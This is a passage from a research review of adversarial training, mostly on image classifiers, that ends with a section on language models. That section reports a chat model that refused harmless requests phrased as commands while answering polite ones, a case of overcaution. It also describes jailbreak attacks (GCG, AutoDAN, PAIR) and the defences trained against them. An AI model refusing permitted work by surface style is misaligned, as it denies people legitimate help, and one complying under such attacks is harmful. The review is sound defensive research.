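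| Setting | Clean accuracy, ten most robust | Gap to median model | Same gap, all robust networks | Gap to best model, ten most robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 93.7% | −5.1 | −11.2 | −5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 93.8% | −4.9 | −6.9 | −5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 74.9% | −15.1 | −23.4 | −21.2 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 77.9% | −4.6 | −9.4 | −13.1 |

### Problems with the comparison

Just over half of the architecture matches are approximate, because nobody has published a standard accuracy for the exact network. For example, VanillaBench compares WideResNet-70-16 with the smaller WideResNet-40-8, which has 95.34% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. On that dataset, excluding the approximate matches hardly changes the average.

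On CIFAR-100 the approximate matches appear to contain an error. VanillaBench puts the most robust CIFAR-100 network, which has 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its matched reference. That reference must be 95.34%, the WideResNet-40-8 figure for CIFAR-10. The largest matched gap on CIFAR-100, 34.48 points, fits the same mistake, because it is the difference between 95.34% and the 60.86% clean accuracy of an early WideResNet-70-16. Measured against the 80.75% that VanillaBench lists for a standard WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100, the most robust network would be only 5.6 points behind. The average gap of −17.5 is therefore too large, and −14.0 is the better estimate, although it is based on only ten networks.

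Models with the same architecture can still differ in how they were trained. VanillaBench uses a standard ResNet-50 with 76.1% accuracy on ImageNet. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) lists one with 80.4%. Using that model as the baseline would widen every ResNet-50 gap by about four points.

About a quarter of the robust CIFAR networks had extra training data, while the matched standard networks generally did not, so the gap in clean accuracy understates how much adversarial training reduces accuracy when both have the same data. The "no extra data" label is unreliable. The best ImageNet model under that label scores 91.0%, the same as the best model overall, but that is the score of CoCa, which was trained on billions of images outside ImageNet.

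Some figure captions in VanillaBench contradict its tables. According to one caption, no robust CIFAR-10 network exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the average in the tables is 87.5%. Another caption gives a range of 4.8 to 7.8 points for exact matches on CIFAR-10, but the range in the table is 2.2 to 15.8. The numbers here come from the tables.

### What a survey can show about cause

A survey compares networks that different groups trained for different purposes, so a gap between two averages isn't enough to establish its cause. Comparing networks with the same architecture rules out one alternative explanation, but the strongest evidence comes from experiments that change only the training method. In Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, clean accuracy fell by 7.9 percentage points, which happens to equal the average for exact matches in VanillaBench.

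Other matched comparisons give similar figures. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared eleven adversarially trained ImageNet networks with standard versions of the same networks. The adversarially trained networks averaged 74% accuracy, and the standard ones averaged 82%. Grabinski and colleagues paired 71 robust networks from RobustBench with standard ones. They trained the standard CIFAR networks themselves, using a single recipe and no extra data.

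That recipe did not suit every architecture. In 19 of the 49 CIFAR-10 pairs, the standard network had less than 90% clean accuracy, and one robust WideResNet-70-16 was more accurate than its standard counterpart (91.1% against 87.9%). In the other 30 pairs, the robust network was 8.8 points less accurate on average. A survey can evidently make adversarial training appear to improve clean accuracy if the standard networks are badly trained.

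Clean and robust accuracy can rise together across unmatched models. Hesse and colleagues found that accuracy and adversarial robustness were positively correlated in 326 ImageNet models, and concluded that this contradicts the idea of a trade-off. But a better architecture or more data can improve both, which would produce the correlation even if adversarial training always lowered accuracy. Their own eleven pairs show such a loss. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), which tested 55 ImageNet models, likewise reports a trade-off between adversarial and natural robustness when the architecture stays the same. Data and architecture probably also explain the smaller gaps of the ten most robust networks, because groups that set robustness records tend to use the best data and the largest networks.

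### Why CIFAR-100 costs more

CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many training images per class as CIFAR-10, and *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) suggests that this is why adversarial training has more trouble with CIFAR-100. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) provide some support in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, where the gap in clean error between standard and adversarially trained networks shrank as the training subsets of CIFAR-10 grew. As with robust accuracy, the loss of clean accuracy appears almost entirely on new images, where more data should help.

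On MNIST, Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered clean error, and that it helped most when there were few training images. When data is scarce, adversarial training seems to reduce clean accuracy only if the robust solution is harder to learn than the ordinary one.

The kind of image may matter as well as the number. *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training* (2021) looked at atypical images, which resemble few others in their class and more or less have to be memorized by a network. On CIFAR-100, which has a large share of these images, including all of them in adversarial training lowered accuracy on typical test images by about 7% without an attack and 8% under attack. The effect was weaker on CIFAR-10.

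CIFAR-100 also has more classes to confuse than CIFAR-10, and even standard networks make more errors on it. In VanillaBench's exact matches, adversarial training raises the clean error rate from about 4% to 12% on CIFAR-10 and from about 22% to 36% on CIFAR-100. The increase is larger on CIFAR-100 in percentage points but larger on CIFAR-10 in relative terms, since the error rate triples on CIFAR-10 and rises by less than two-thirds on CIFAR-100.

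The number of classes alone cannot explain the size of the gap, since ImageNet has a thousand classes and a matched gap of only 8.5 points. ImageNet also has more than twice as many training images per class as CIFAR-100, larger images and half the ℓ∞ budget, and no survey separates the effects of these factors.

### Has the cost shrunk?

The table gives the average clean accuracy of the robust networks published each year and the gap to the best standard model up to that year.

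| Year | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞: clean accuracy | Gap | ImageNet: clean accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.1% | −6.4 | | |
| 2019 | 87.0% | −12.4 | 62.6% | −25.0 |
| 2020 | 84.6% | −14.9 | 60.3% | −30.0 |
| 2021 | 88.4% | −11.1 | | |
| 2022 | 87.5% | −12.0 | 72.6% | −18.4 |
| 2023 | 93.2% | −6.3 | 75.9% | −15.1 |
| 2024 | 91.4% | −8.1 | 77.4% | −13.7 |

The gap has roughly halved since 2020 on both datasets. The 2018 gap is misleadingly small because VanillaBench uses 93.57% as that year's best standard accuracy on CIFAR-10, although the standard network of Mądry and colleagues had already reached 95.2% in 2017.

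On CIFAR-10, much of the progress in clean accuracy remains when only networks of the same architecture are compared. The clean accuracy of the WideResNet-70-16 networks described earlier rose by eight points between 2020 and 2023, mainly because of generated images. The vision transformer of Wu and colleagues has higher clean accuracy than any CIFAR-10 network in VanillaBench's ℓ∞ setting. A standard network might also gain from generated images, so these figures do not show exactly how much the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training itself has shrunk.

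The ImageNet trend is harder to interpret because the architectures changed. The averages for 2019 and 2020 come from five ResNets, while later entries include transformers and modern convolutional networks that are more accurate even with standard training. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* retested some of these networks on the same 1,000 pictures, which allows two comparisons within an architecture. Between a 2022 and a 2024 version of the Swin-B transformer, clean accuracy rose from 75.3% to 79.1% and AutoAttack accuracy from 38.8% to 53.1%. But between a 2020 and a 2024 version of WideResNet-50-2, clean accuracy fell from 70.5% to 69.6%, while AutoAttack accuracy rose from 40.0% to 42.4%. Better training has clearly helped some architectures, but the yearly averages probably overstate the effect.

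### Which classes lose accuracy

Clean accuracy can fall by more than twenty points in a single class when the average loss is eight. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, compared error rates by class for a CIFAR-10 network trained with and without PGD. The table gives the two classes with the highest errors under standard training and two with the lowest. When attacked with PGD, the network with standard training misclassified every image.

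| Class | Clean error, standard | Clean error, PGD-trained | Increase | PGD-trained, under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 23.5 | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 16.9 | 66.4% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 4.3 | 34.3% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 2.9 | 40.8% |

Cats lost the most clean accuracy and gained the least robustness. Xu and colleagues saw similar patterns with another architecture, on the house-number dataset SVHN, and with ℓ2 training. They describe the differences between classes as negligible in standard networks, but in their own figures the error rate for cats is six times that for cars. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, conclude that standard networks do have these differences and that adversarial training tends to widen them. Adversarial training roughly tripled the error rate for both cats and cars, so cars did as badly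 in proportion.

Xu and colleagues also built a mathematical model in which a hard class loses accuracy and an easy one gains it. A version with one input shows how. Suppose the easy class is centred at −2 with a standard deviation of 1, the hard class is centred at 2 with a standard deviation of 2, and both are equally common. The most accurate cutoff between them is −0.34, which misclassifies 5% of the easy class and 12% of the hard one.

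An attacker who can move any input by 1 in effect brings the centres to −1 and 1. The best cutoff is then 0.24, which misclassifies only 1% of clean inputs from the easy class but 19% from the hard one. The easy class is clustered more tightly around its centre, so moving the cutoff away from it prevents more errors there than it adds in the hard class. The model explains why hard classes lose more accuracy, but on CIFAR-10 the easy classes lost accuracy too, so there must also be other causes.

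#### Later measurements

In *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class*, Pethick, Chrysos and Cevher (2023) obtained a clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 82.4% on average and 63.3% for the worst class. Under attack, the figures were 51.4% and 23.5%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under attack was 28% on average and 0% for the worst class, although the lowest of 100 class scores is partly due to chance when each class has only 100 test images.

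ImageNet seems less affected. Hesse and colleagues score the balance between classes on a scale where 1 means equal accuracy and confidence in every class, and adversarial training lowered the average only from 0.80 to 0.78. The budget may also matter, since *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) cites 2022 work in which training with a larger budget increased the variance between classes.

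Studies disagree on whether more robust networks are more uneven across classes. Croce and colleagues divided the standard deviation of robust accuracy across classes by the average, and found that this ratio fell as CIFAR-10 networks became more robust. Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, instead measured the gap between the best and worst class for 17 ℓ2-trained CIFAR-10 networks, and found that this gap tended to grow with robustness.

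Both can be true, because one measure is relative and the other absolute. In Shah and colleagues' results, the distance grew from 0.20 for the network of Rice and colleagues to 0.33 for a much more robust one trained with extra data, while the Gini coefficient, a relative measure of inequality, fell from 0.31 to 0.14. Their score is a guaranteed lower bound that depends on how confident a network is, so part of the growth in distance may reflect confidence. Shah and colleagues agree with the earlier work about which classes are weakest. Cats were weakest in 13 of the 17 networks and dogs in the other four.

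Part of the imbalance between classes is avoidable. Pethick and colleagues sampled classes with a high loss more often during training, which raised the worst class's clean accuracy from 63.3% to 68.3% and its robust accuracy from 23.5% to 32.0%. Average clean accuracy rose slightly, to 83.1%, but average robust accuracy fell by 1.2 points.

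## Experiments in recovering clean accuracy

Many groups have tried to recover the clean accuracy that adversarial training loses. New training methods usually improve on PGD training by a point or two when the network and data are held fixed and the test is AutoAttack. Some methods appear to do far better, but their robustness has often depended on the attack used in the test. Mixing a robust network with a standard one recovers more clean accuracy, but it requires a second network and usually more data.

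### TRADES

A network can fail on an attacked image in two ways. It may already misclassify the clean image, or it may classify the clean image correctly and change its answer after the attack. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, built TRADES on this split:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of inputs that a network classifies correctly but an attacker can push across its decision boundary. If a network misclassifies 15 of 100 clean images and an attacker can make it misclassify 35 of the other 85, the boundary error is 35% and the robust error is 50%.

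PGD training has a single loss that covers both kinds of failure, so the designer cannot weigh one against the other. TRADES gives each its own term:

min over θ of E[ L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ of D(f(x), f(x′)) ]

Here f(x) is the list of class probabilities for the clean image, x′ is any allowed alteration of it, and D measures how much the two predictions differ. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence for D, Σ p′ ln(p′/p), where p and p′ are the probabilities before and after the attack. The training attack therefore maximizes the change in the prediction without using the label. D is at its minimum of zero at the clean image, so its gradient there is also zero, and the attack has to start from a tiny random shift.

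The weight β sets how much the divergence between the clean and attacked predictions counts relative to the clean loss. Suppose one network gives the correct one of two classes a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 under attack, while a second, less confident on the clean image, gives it 0.7 and 0.6. The first has a clean loss of 0.11 and a divergence of 0.31, and the second has 0.36 and 0.02. With β = 0.5, the total losses are 0.26 and 0.37, so training favors the first network. With β = 6, they are 1.97 and 0.49, so it favors the second.

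Zhang and colleagues varied β for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 and twenty-step PGD as the test.

| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As β increases, each added point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.4 increased robust accuracy by 15 points and reduced clean accuracy by 3.4, but raising it from 3 to 5 increased robust accuracy by only one point and reduced clean accuracy by two. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.1, clean accuracy varied by only a quarter of a point across the whole range of β.

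With a larger network, TRADES seemed to improve both clean and robust accuracy. At β = 1, it reached 88.6% clean accuracy and 49.1% under PGD, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. But different research groups trained the two networks, and PGD can overestimate the robustness of TRADES models, a problem that *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) examines.

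Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) compare the two methods more fairly in *Robust Alignment*, using the same architecture for both and testing with AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 had 82.9% clean and 46.7% robust accuracy after PGD training, and 79.7% and 47.6% after TRADES. With a WideResNet-28-10, TRADES had 0.9 points more robust accuracy than PGD training and 2.1 points less clean accuracy. TRADES is thus a convenient way to choose a balance between the two, but in these tests its higher robust accuracy still came with lower clean accuracy.

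The TRADES entry came first of about 2,000 in a 2018 competition on small ImageNet pictures, where other entrants attacked each defence while seeing only its predicted labels. The organizers ranked defences by the average ℓ2 size of the change needed to fool them, and TRADES beat the runner-up by 11.4%. The ranking does not separate the effect of the TRADES loss from that of the network or the rest of the training.

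### Changing the gradients

When a program trains on clean and adversarial losses together, their gradients can pull the parameters in different directions. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, argue that averaging the two gradients leads to a poor compromise. They showed, with a first-order approximation, that their measure of the conflict grows at most with the square of an ℓ2 budget. Their method replaces the average with this rule:

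1. Compute the gradient of the clean loss and the gradient of the adversarial loss with respect to the parameters.
2. If the cosine between them is above a threshold γ, update the parameters with the clean gradient alone.
3. Otherwise, add just enough of the clean gradient to the adversarial one to raise the cosine between the sum and the clean gradient to γ.

If the clean gradient is (1, 0), the adversarial gradient is (0, 1) and γ is 0.8, the program adds 1.33 times the clean gradient to the adversarial gradient, which gives (1.33, 1). A plain average points in the direction (1, 1), so the rule gives more weight to clean accuracy than averaging does.

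For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the rule raised clean accuracy from 82.4% to 86.6% and accuracy under PGD from 47.0% to 74.4%. The gain under PGD is almost certainly an illusion, because AutoAttack reduced the same network's accuracy to 35.2%. With γ = 0.9, clean accuracy was 90.1% and accuracy under AutoAttack was 24.7%. For comparison, the PGD-trained ResNet-18 in *Robust Alignment* was 3.7 points less accurate on clean images and 11.5 points more accurate under AutoAttack.

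Increasing the PGD budget from 8/255 to 32/255 lowered the network's accuracy only to 70.3%, a sign of gradient masking. The averaged baseline also lost fewer than nine points, so the PGD attack itself was probably too weak for the larger budgets.

Xue and colleagues tried to rule out gradient masking by running the gradient-free Square Attack, and their networks did better than the baselines. But a standard network, trained without adversarial examples, kept 70.3% accuracy in that test, so the attack was too weak to rule out masking.

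The conference version, by Xue, Wang and colleagues (2025), also titled *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, recommends the method for fine-tuning small modules added to large models, because handling two gradients takes a lot of computation. Its fine-tuning results may be more reliable, but the CIFAR-10 results above are not evidence that the method avoids the trade-off.

### Changing the labels

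Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, question whether a network should have to give a clean image and its attacked copy the same label. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with four adversarial training methods and found that most attacked test images fooled either all four networks or none. Up to 40% of attacked images were consistently misclassified, and they concluded that requiring the same label is too strict.

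DUCAT adds a *dummy class* for every real one, so a CIFAR-10 network has twenty outputs. During training, the label for a clean image of a cat puts most of its weight on "cat" and the rest on "dummy cat", while the label for an attacked image of a cat puts most of its weight on "dummy cat". After training, a step outside the network converts any "dummy cat" prediction to "cat".

Adding dummy classes to PGD training reportedly raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.9% to 88.8% and its AutoAttack accuracy from 46.7% to 58.6%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose from 56.6% to 70.7%, while AutoAttack accuracy stayed at about 25%. Within each comparison, the network and data were the same.

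AutoAttack, however, is poorly suited to testing this defence. It is designed to move the network's prediction off the true class, and an easy way to do that is to shift it to the dummy twin, which the final step turns back into the correct answer. If an attacked image of a cat gets probabilities of 0.1 for "cat", 0.7 for "dummy cat" and 0.2 for "dog", the high loss on "cat" suggests that the attack is working, but the final answer is still "cat". To change that answer, an attack has to raise "dog" above both cat classes.

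*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) describes an attack that takes the dummy classes into account. Against dummy-class defences, it typically fools more images within three steps than AutoAttack does in 4,900. The paper concludes that the high robustness reported for these defences is misleading. The gain in clean accuracy is real, but the 58.6% overstates robustness and isn't evidence that both accuracies rose.

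An early warning came in the original experiments, when a version with completely separate labels for clean and attacked images did extremely well under ten-step PGD but collapsed under AutoAttack. Softer labels fixed that failure, but the network could still assign attacked images to classes that AutoAttack was not built to consider.

### Changing the perturbations or the representation

*Robust Alignment* weakens the training attack only on *boundary images*, which the network classifies correctly but which an attack with a tenth of the usual budget can cause it to misclassify. In the experiments behind this choice, weakening the attack on boundary images had almost no effect on the network's robustness, and a suitably weak attack improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on the other images greatly reduced robustness.

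It also adds a consistency penalty. The program makes two randomly edited copies of an image, x₁ and x₂, attacks both to get x₁′ and x₂′, and blends the results. With equal shares, the penalty pushes the network towards

f(½x₁′ + ½x₂′) = ½f(x₁) + ½f(x₂)

The aim is for the network's internal response to follow changes in the input smoothly, as long as the predicted label stays correct.

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, arrived at a similar penalty from a different observation. They measured how much an attack changed a CIFAR-10 network's raw class scores. In a PGD-trained network, the scores changed less on images where the attack succeeded than where it failed. In a standard network with random noise, the opposite was true.

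Wang and Liu infer that adversarial training suppresses changes on the hard images too much, which leaves the decision boundary poorly placed. A simpler possibility is that the network has low confidence on hard images, so a small change in the scores is enough to flip the answer.

The penalty encourages the model's scores to change evenly along the line from the clean image to the attacked one. If the score for "cat" is 4 on the clean image and 1 after the attack, it should be 2.5 halfway between them. A score of 3.8 at the midpoint, followed by a sudden drop, would incur a large penalty.

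The table gives the results for a ResNet-18 under AutoAttack, averaged over three runs.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 82.9% | 46.7% | 56.6% | 25.0% |
| TRADES | 79.7% | 47.6% | 55.4% | 24.5% |
| Robust Alignment | 83.7% | 47.9% | 58.5% | 25.7% |
| Wang and Liu | 83.2% | 48.0% | 58.2% | 24.9% |

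These gains are believable because they are modest and come from comparisons that use equal networks and data and a strong attack. But they are small compared with the remaining gap in clean accuracy, since standard networks usually reach about 95% on CIFAR-10.

Weight averaging makes PGD training a stronger baseline. On a slightly different network, PGD training with weight averaging reached 83.5% clean accuracy and 49.9% accuracy under AutoAttack. Robust Alignment, combined with a strong recipe that includes weight averaging, reached 82.8% and 51.7%, and Wang and Liu's method reached 82.6% and 51.0%. Both methods were more robust than the baseline but lost some clean accuracy.

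A change can easily improve one accuracy at the expense of the other. In the same comparison, MMA, an earlier method that adapts the attack budget to each image, had 85.5% clean accuracy but only 37.2% under AutoAttack. GAIRAT, another earlier method, gives more weight to images near the decision boundary. It was worse than PGD with weight averaging on both measures, with 78.7% clean accuracy and 37.7% under AutoAttack.

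Wang and Liu also report improvements for ℓ2 attacks, but with networks trained separately on those attacks. These results show that the method works in a second norm, but not whether a network trained in one norm resists attacks in the other.

### Training several learners

In *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025), separate copies of a network learn separate tasks. One copy trains on clean images and another on ℓ∞ attacks, and a third can train on ℓ2 attacks. Each copy may use its own learning rate and optimizer. A global network collects their parameters after every minibatch:

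θ_g ← 0.999 θ_g + 0.001 [γ θ₁ + (1 − γ) θ₂]

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of two copies, and γ sets how much each contributes to the average. After an initial period, the program regularly overwrites the copies with the global parameters to keep them close enough to be worth averaging. The finished model is a single network of ordinary size.

The paper reports that this reduces the loss of clean accuracy and the conflict between ℓ∞ and ℓ2 robustness, and that the benefits extend to some unseen perturbations. However, the global update is a form of weight averaging, which makes PGD training more robust even without separate learners. A fair test of separate learners would therefore compare them with PGD training that uses the same averaging.

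### Mixing a robust and a standard classifier

A designer can also leave the robust network alone and combine its answers with those of a standard network. If g(x) and h(x) are the class probabilities from the standard and robust networks, the mixture is

(1 − α) g(x) + α h(x)

Mixing the two networks' output probabilities works if the robust network is more confident when it is right under attack than when it is wrong on a clean image. For example, the robust network might give a clean image of a cat 0.4 for "cat" and 0.5 for "dog", while the standard network gives 0.99 for "cat". With a weight of α = 0.6 on the robust network, the mixture gives "cat" about 0.64, which corrects the mistake.

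Suppose an attack on an image of a cat makes the standard network give "dog" a probability of 1, while the robust network gives "cat" 0.8 and "dog" 0.1. The mixture still gives "cat" the higher probability, 0.48 to 0.46. In general, the standard network cannot change the answer if the robust network's lead for the correct class stays above (1 − α)/α, which is 0.67 here. With a lead of 0.5, this attack would succeed.

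Yatong Bai and colleagues developed two versions. *Adaptive smoothing* (2023) adds a small network that chooses α for each image, giving the robust network more weight when the image looks attacked. *MixedNUTS* (2024) keeps α fixed and transforms the robust network's scores to widen the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers, without further training either network.

These mixtures have the smallest gaps in clean accuracy on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard. Adaptive smoothing and MixedNUTS both have 95.2% clean accuracy, and their accuracies under AutoAttack are 68.1% and 69.7%. On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS raised the clean accuracy of the leaderboard's best robust network from 75.2% to 83.1% and lowered its AutoAttack accuracy by 0.9 points.

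The comparison with a single robust network is unequal because the mixture runs two networks on every image, and its standard network learned from a larger image collection before training on CIFAR. This matters little to someone who wants a better classifier and can run both networks, but the mixture does not show how to train one network to be both accurate and robust.

There is some reason to trust the robustness, because the lead condition holds whatever the attacker does to the standard network. A tester can attack the robust network alone and count the images on which its lead stays large enough. The count is still an estimate, since a better attack might shrink the lead further. AutoAttack may also be less effective against very confident outputs, whose gradients can vanish, and adaptive smoothing adds another network for the attacker to exploit. Other leaderboard entries that added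 components to a robust network lost two to seven points when attackers adapted to them.

Against unseen attacks, the mixture is little more accurate than its robust network alone. If a rotation or a patch makes the robust network misclassify an image, the standard network will rarely correct the mixture's answer.

### When adversarial examples raise clean accuracy

Training on adversarial examples can improve clean accuracy if the designer gives up on robustness. The best-known case is *AdvProp* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, 2019), which trains ImageNet networks on clean and adversarial images together. It raised the clean accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network, from 84.5% to 85.2% without extra images.

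AdvProp depends on normalizing clean and adversarial pictures separately during training. Many networks use *batch normalization*, which shifts and scales the values in each layer according to their average and spread. If a value averages 1 on clean pictures and 3 on adversarial ones, a shared average of 2 suits neither. AdvProp keeps separate normalization statistics for each kind, shares nearly all the other parameters, and uses only the clean statistics after training. The adversarial pictures then serve as a difficult form of data augmentation.

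Adversarial training can also improve a network's accuracy on a task it learns later. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, trained networks on ImageNet with ℓ2 attacks of various sizes and then adapted them to twelve other image datasets. The robust networks were less accurate than standard ones on ImageNet but often more accurate on the new tasks.

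The best perturbation budget depends on the new task, and for many datasets it is small. A larger budget may produce more useful internal features, but it also lowers ImageNet accuracy further, and higher ImageNet accuracy helps transfer. The gain is in clean accuracy on the new task after final training on ordinary images, so it doesn't show whether the adapted network still resists attacks.

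## Evidence from text, language models and network traffic

Outside image classification, adversarial training also makes models more robust to the attacks used in training, and it usually makes them less accurate or less useful on ordinary inputs. The evidence on unseen attacks is more mixed. Some language models resist written attacks after training only on small changes to their internal representations, though this may be partly because they refuse more requests of every kind. The sizes of these effects cannot be compared with the image results, because a pixel-change limit of 8/255 has no equivalent in words, and refusal rates and image classification accuracy measure different things.

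### Gradients for embeddings but not for words

A language model splits text into *tokens* (words or parts of words) and looks up a list of numbers for each, its *embedding*. The model's loss has a gradient with respect to these numbers, but someone typing a prompt can change them only by choosing different tokens. Suppose "good" has the embedding (1.0, 0.2) and the gradient points towards (0.9, 0.3). No word has that embedding, and the nearest one in that direction might be "fine" at (0.7, 0.6). That is 0.5 away from "good", so the gradient at "good" may predict the loss there poorly.

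Adversarial training on text generates attacks in two ways. Some methods search over tokens, using gradients to suggest replacements and then running the model to see which ones work. The search is slow because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^90 strings of twenty tokens. Other methods run PGD on the token embeddings, with a limit on how far each embedding may move. This is fast, but the model trains on embeddings that don't correspond to any text a user could type.

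An embedding attack shifts every token's embedding slightly, while a typed attack replaces whole tokens or adds new ones. These perturbations barely overlap, so practically every typed attack is unseen for a model trained against embedding attacks.

### Text classifiers

In *Adaptive Adversarial Training for Balancing Model Robustness and Standard Performance* (2025), Zhu, Liu and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They used the SST-2 dataset, which has 67,349 training sentences and 872 test sentences. As they increased the step size of PGD on the embeddings from 0.01 to 0.05, robust accuracy rose and clean accuracy fell. With larger steps, training failed to converge.

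The table gives results for a step size of 0.04. TextFooler and BAE replace words, and TextBugger also alters characters. AdvGLUE is a fixed collection of adversarial sentences prepared by people. FreeLB is a milder variant of PGD training.

| Training | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BAE | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.3% | 8.1% | 26.8% | 33.7% | 31.3% |
| PGD | 89.1% | 13.0% | 32.2% | 35.2% | 39.1% |
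| FreeLB | 92.2% | 10.0% | 34.1% | 37.7% | 30.1% |
| TRADES | 87.2% | 9.5% | 29.5% | 35.4% | 31.0% |
| PGD with learned step weights | 89.0% | 16.1% | 35.7% | 40.0% | 43.4% |

PGD training lowered clean accuracy by three points and raised accuracy under attack by only two to eight points. With so few test sentences, the smallest of these gains could be chance. The gain was larger on news articles (AG News), where accuracy under TextFooler rose from 20.5% to 37.2% and clean accuracy fell by one point. On longer film reviews (IMDB), the gain was less than two points.

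Zhu and colleagues explain the trade-off with an approximation. Each attack step δₜ is the step size α times the gradient, so it raises the loss by about δₜ²/α. Adding up k steps gives

adversarial loss ≈ clean loss + (1/α) Σ δₜ²

Larger steps make the second term dominate, so training puts less weight on clean accuracy. PGD training uses the loss after the last step, which includes each step's contribution in full. FreeLB averages the loss over all the steps, so later steps count for less. With five equal steps, the second term has a total weight of 5 in PGD training and 3 in FreeLB, which fits FreeLB's higher clean accuracy. The method in the last row of the table learns a weight for each step.

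Training on real word substitutions helped far more. When Zhu and colleagues added TextFooler's altered sentences to the training data, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 16.1% to 52.5%, and clean accuracy rose to 92.7%. The test used only TextFooler, so it does not show how well the model would resist other attacks. Zhu and colleagues warn that even a gain under a different attack could be misleading, because attack programs draw on the same lists of replacement words.

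### Language models trained to refuse

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers look for prompts that make the models comply anyway. The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that a model answers under attack. This rate means little without a measure of usefulness, because a model can reach 0% by refusing every request, much as the smallest MNIST networks minimized their worst-case loss by ignoring the image.

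#### Training on prompts found with gradients

In *HarmBench* (2024), a standard test of attacks and defences, Mantas Mazeika's group introduced R2D2, the first adversarial training method to work well on chat models. R2D2 trains against GCG, an attack that uses gradients to find a string of tokens that makes a harmful answer more likely when added to a request. A single GCG search took 20 minutes on one processor, so 500 training steps with eight new attacks each would have taken more than 1,300 processor-hours.

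R2D2 avoids most of this by keeping a pool of 180 attack prompts and improving them as the model changes, an idea borrowed from "free" adversarial training for images. In each round, the program does the following:

1. Pick eight prompts from the pool and run five steps of GCG on each against the current model.
2. Update the model to make the harmful answers less likely and a fixed refusal more likely.
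3. In the same update, train on ordinary conversations so that the model stays useful.

Every 50 rounds, the program resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. The whole run took 128 processor-hours.

GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests to the trained model, compared with 30.2% for the next most robust model, Llama 2 13B Chat. R2D2 also lowered the success rate of every other attack tested, but by less for attacks unlike GCG, such as those in which another language model writes the prompts. The group concluded that broad robustness may require training on several different attacks. The trained model seemed to lose little usefulness, scoring 6.0 on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, against 6.5 for a comparable model.

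A later test found a much larger loss of performance on harmless requests. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, wrote 40 harmless requests in the same commanding style as HarmBench's harmful ones. The R2D2 model answered only 42.5% of them. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered the same request phrased politely, and polite phrasing also got it to answer some harmful requests. The model had partly learned to refuse a style of sentence. Standard knowledge tests had not revealed the problem because they usually leave out chat formatting, and the model refused far more often with it.

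#### Training on perturbed embeddings

In their method, CAT, Xhonneux and colleagues replaced the search over tokens with ten steps of PGD on the embeddings of the harmful request. For Mistral-7B, each embedding could move by up to 5% of the average embedding length. A variant, CAPO, replaces the ordinary conversations in training with a penalty for moving too far from the model's original behaviour.

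They calculate that R2D2 needs at least 299 times as much computation, assuming 2,000 training steps with 32 attacks each. *HarmBench* describes 500 steps with eight attacks each, which would lower the ratio to about 20.

The table gives their results. AutoDAN evolves whole prompts with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR uses another language model to write and revise prompts. CAT and CAPO training did not include AutoDAN, PAIR or GCG.

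| Model | Harmless requests answered | MT-Bench | GCG success | AutoDAN success | PAIR success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 97.5% | 8.1 | 25% | 12.5% | 40% |
| with CAT | 65% | 7.4 | 5% | 2.5% | 40% |
| with CAPO | 90% | 7.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 6.7 | 87.5% | 65% | 90% |
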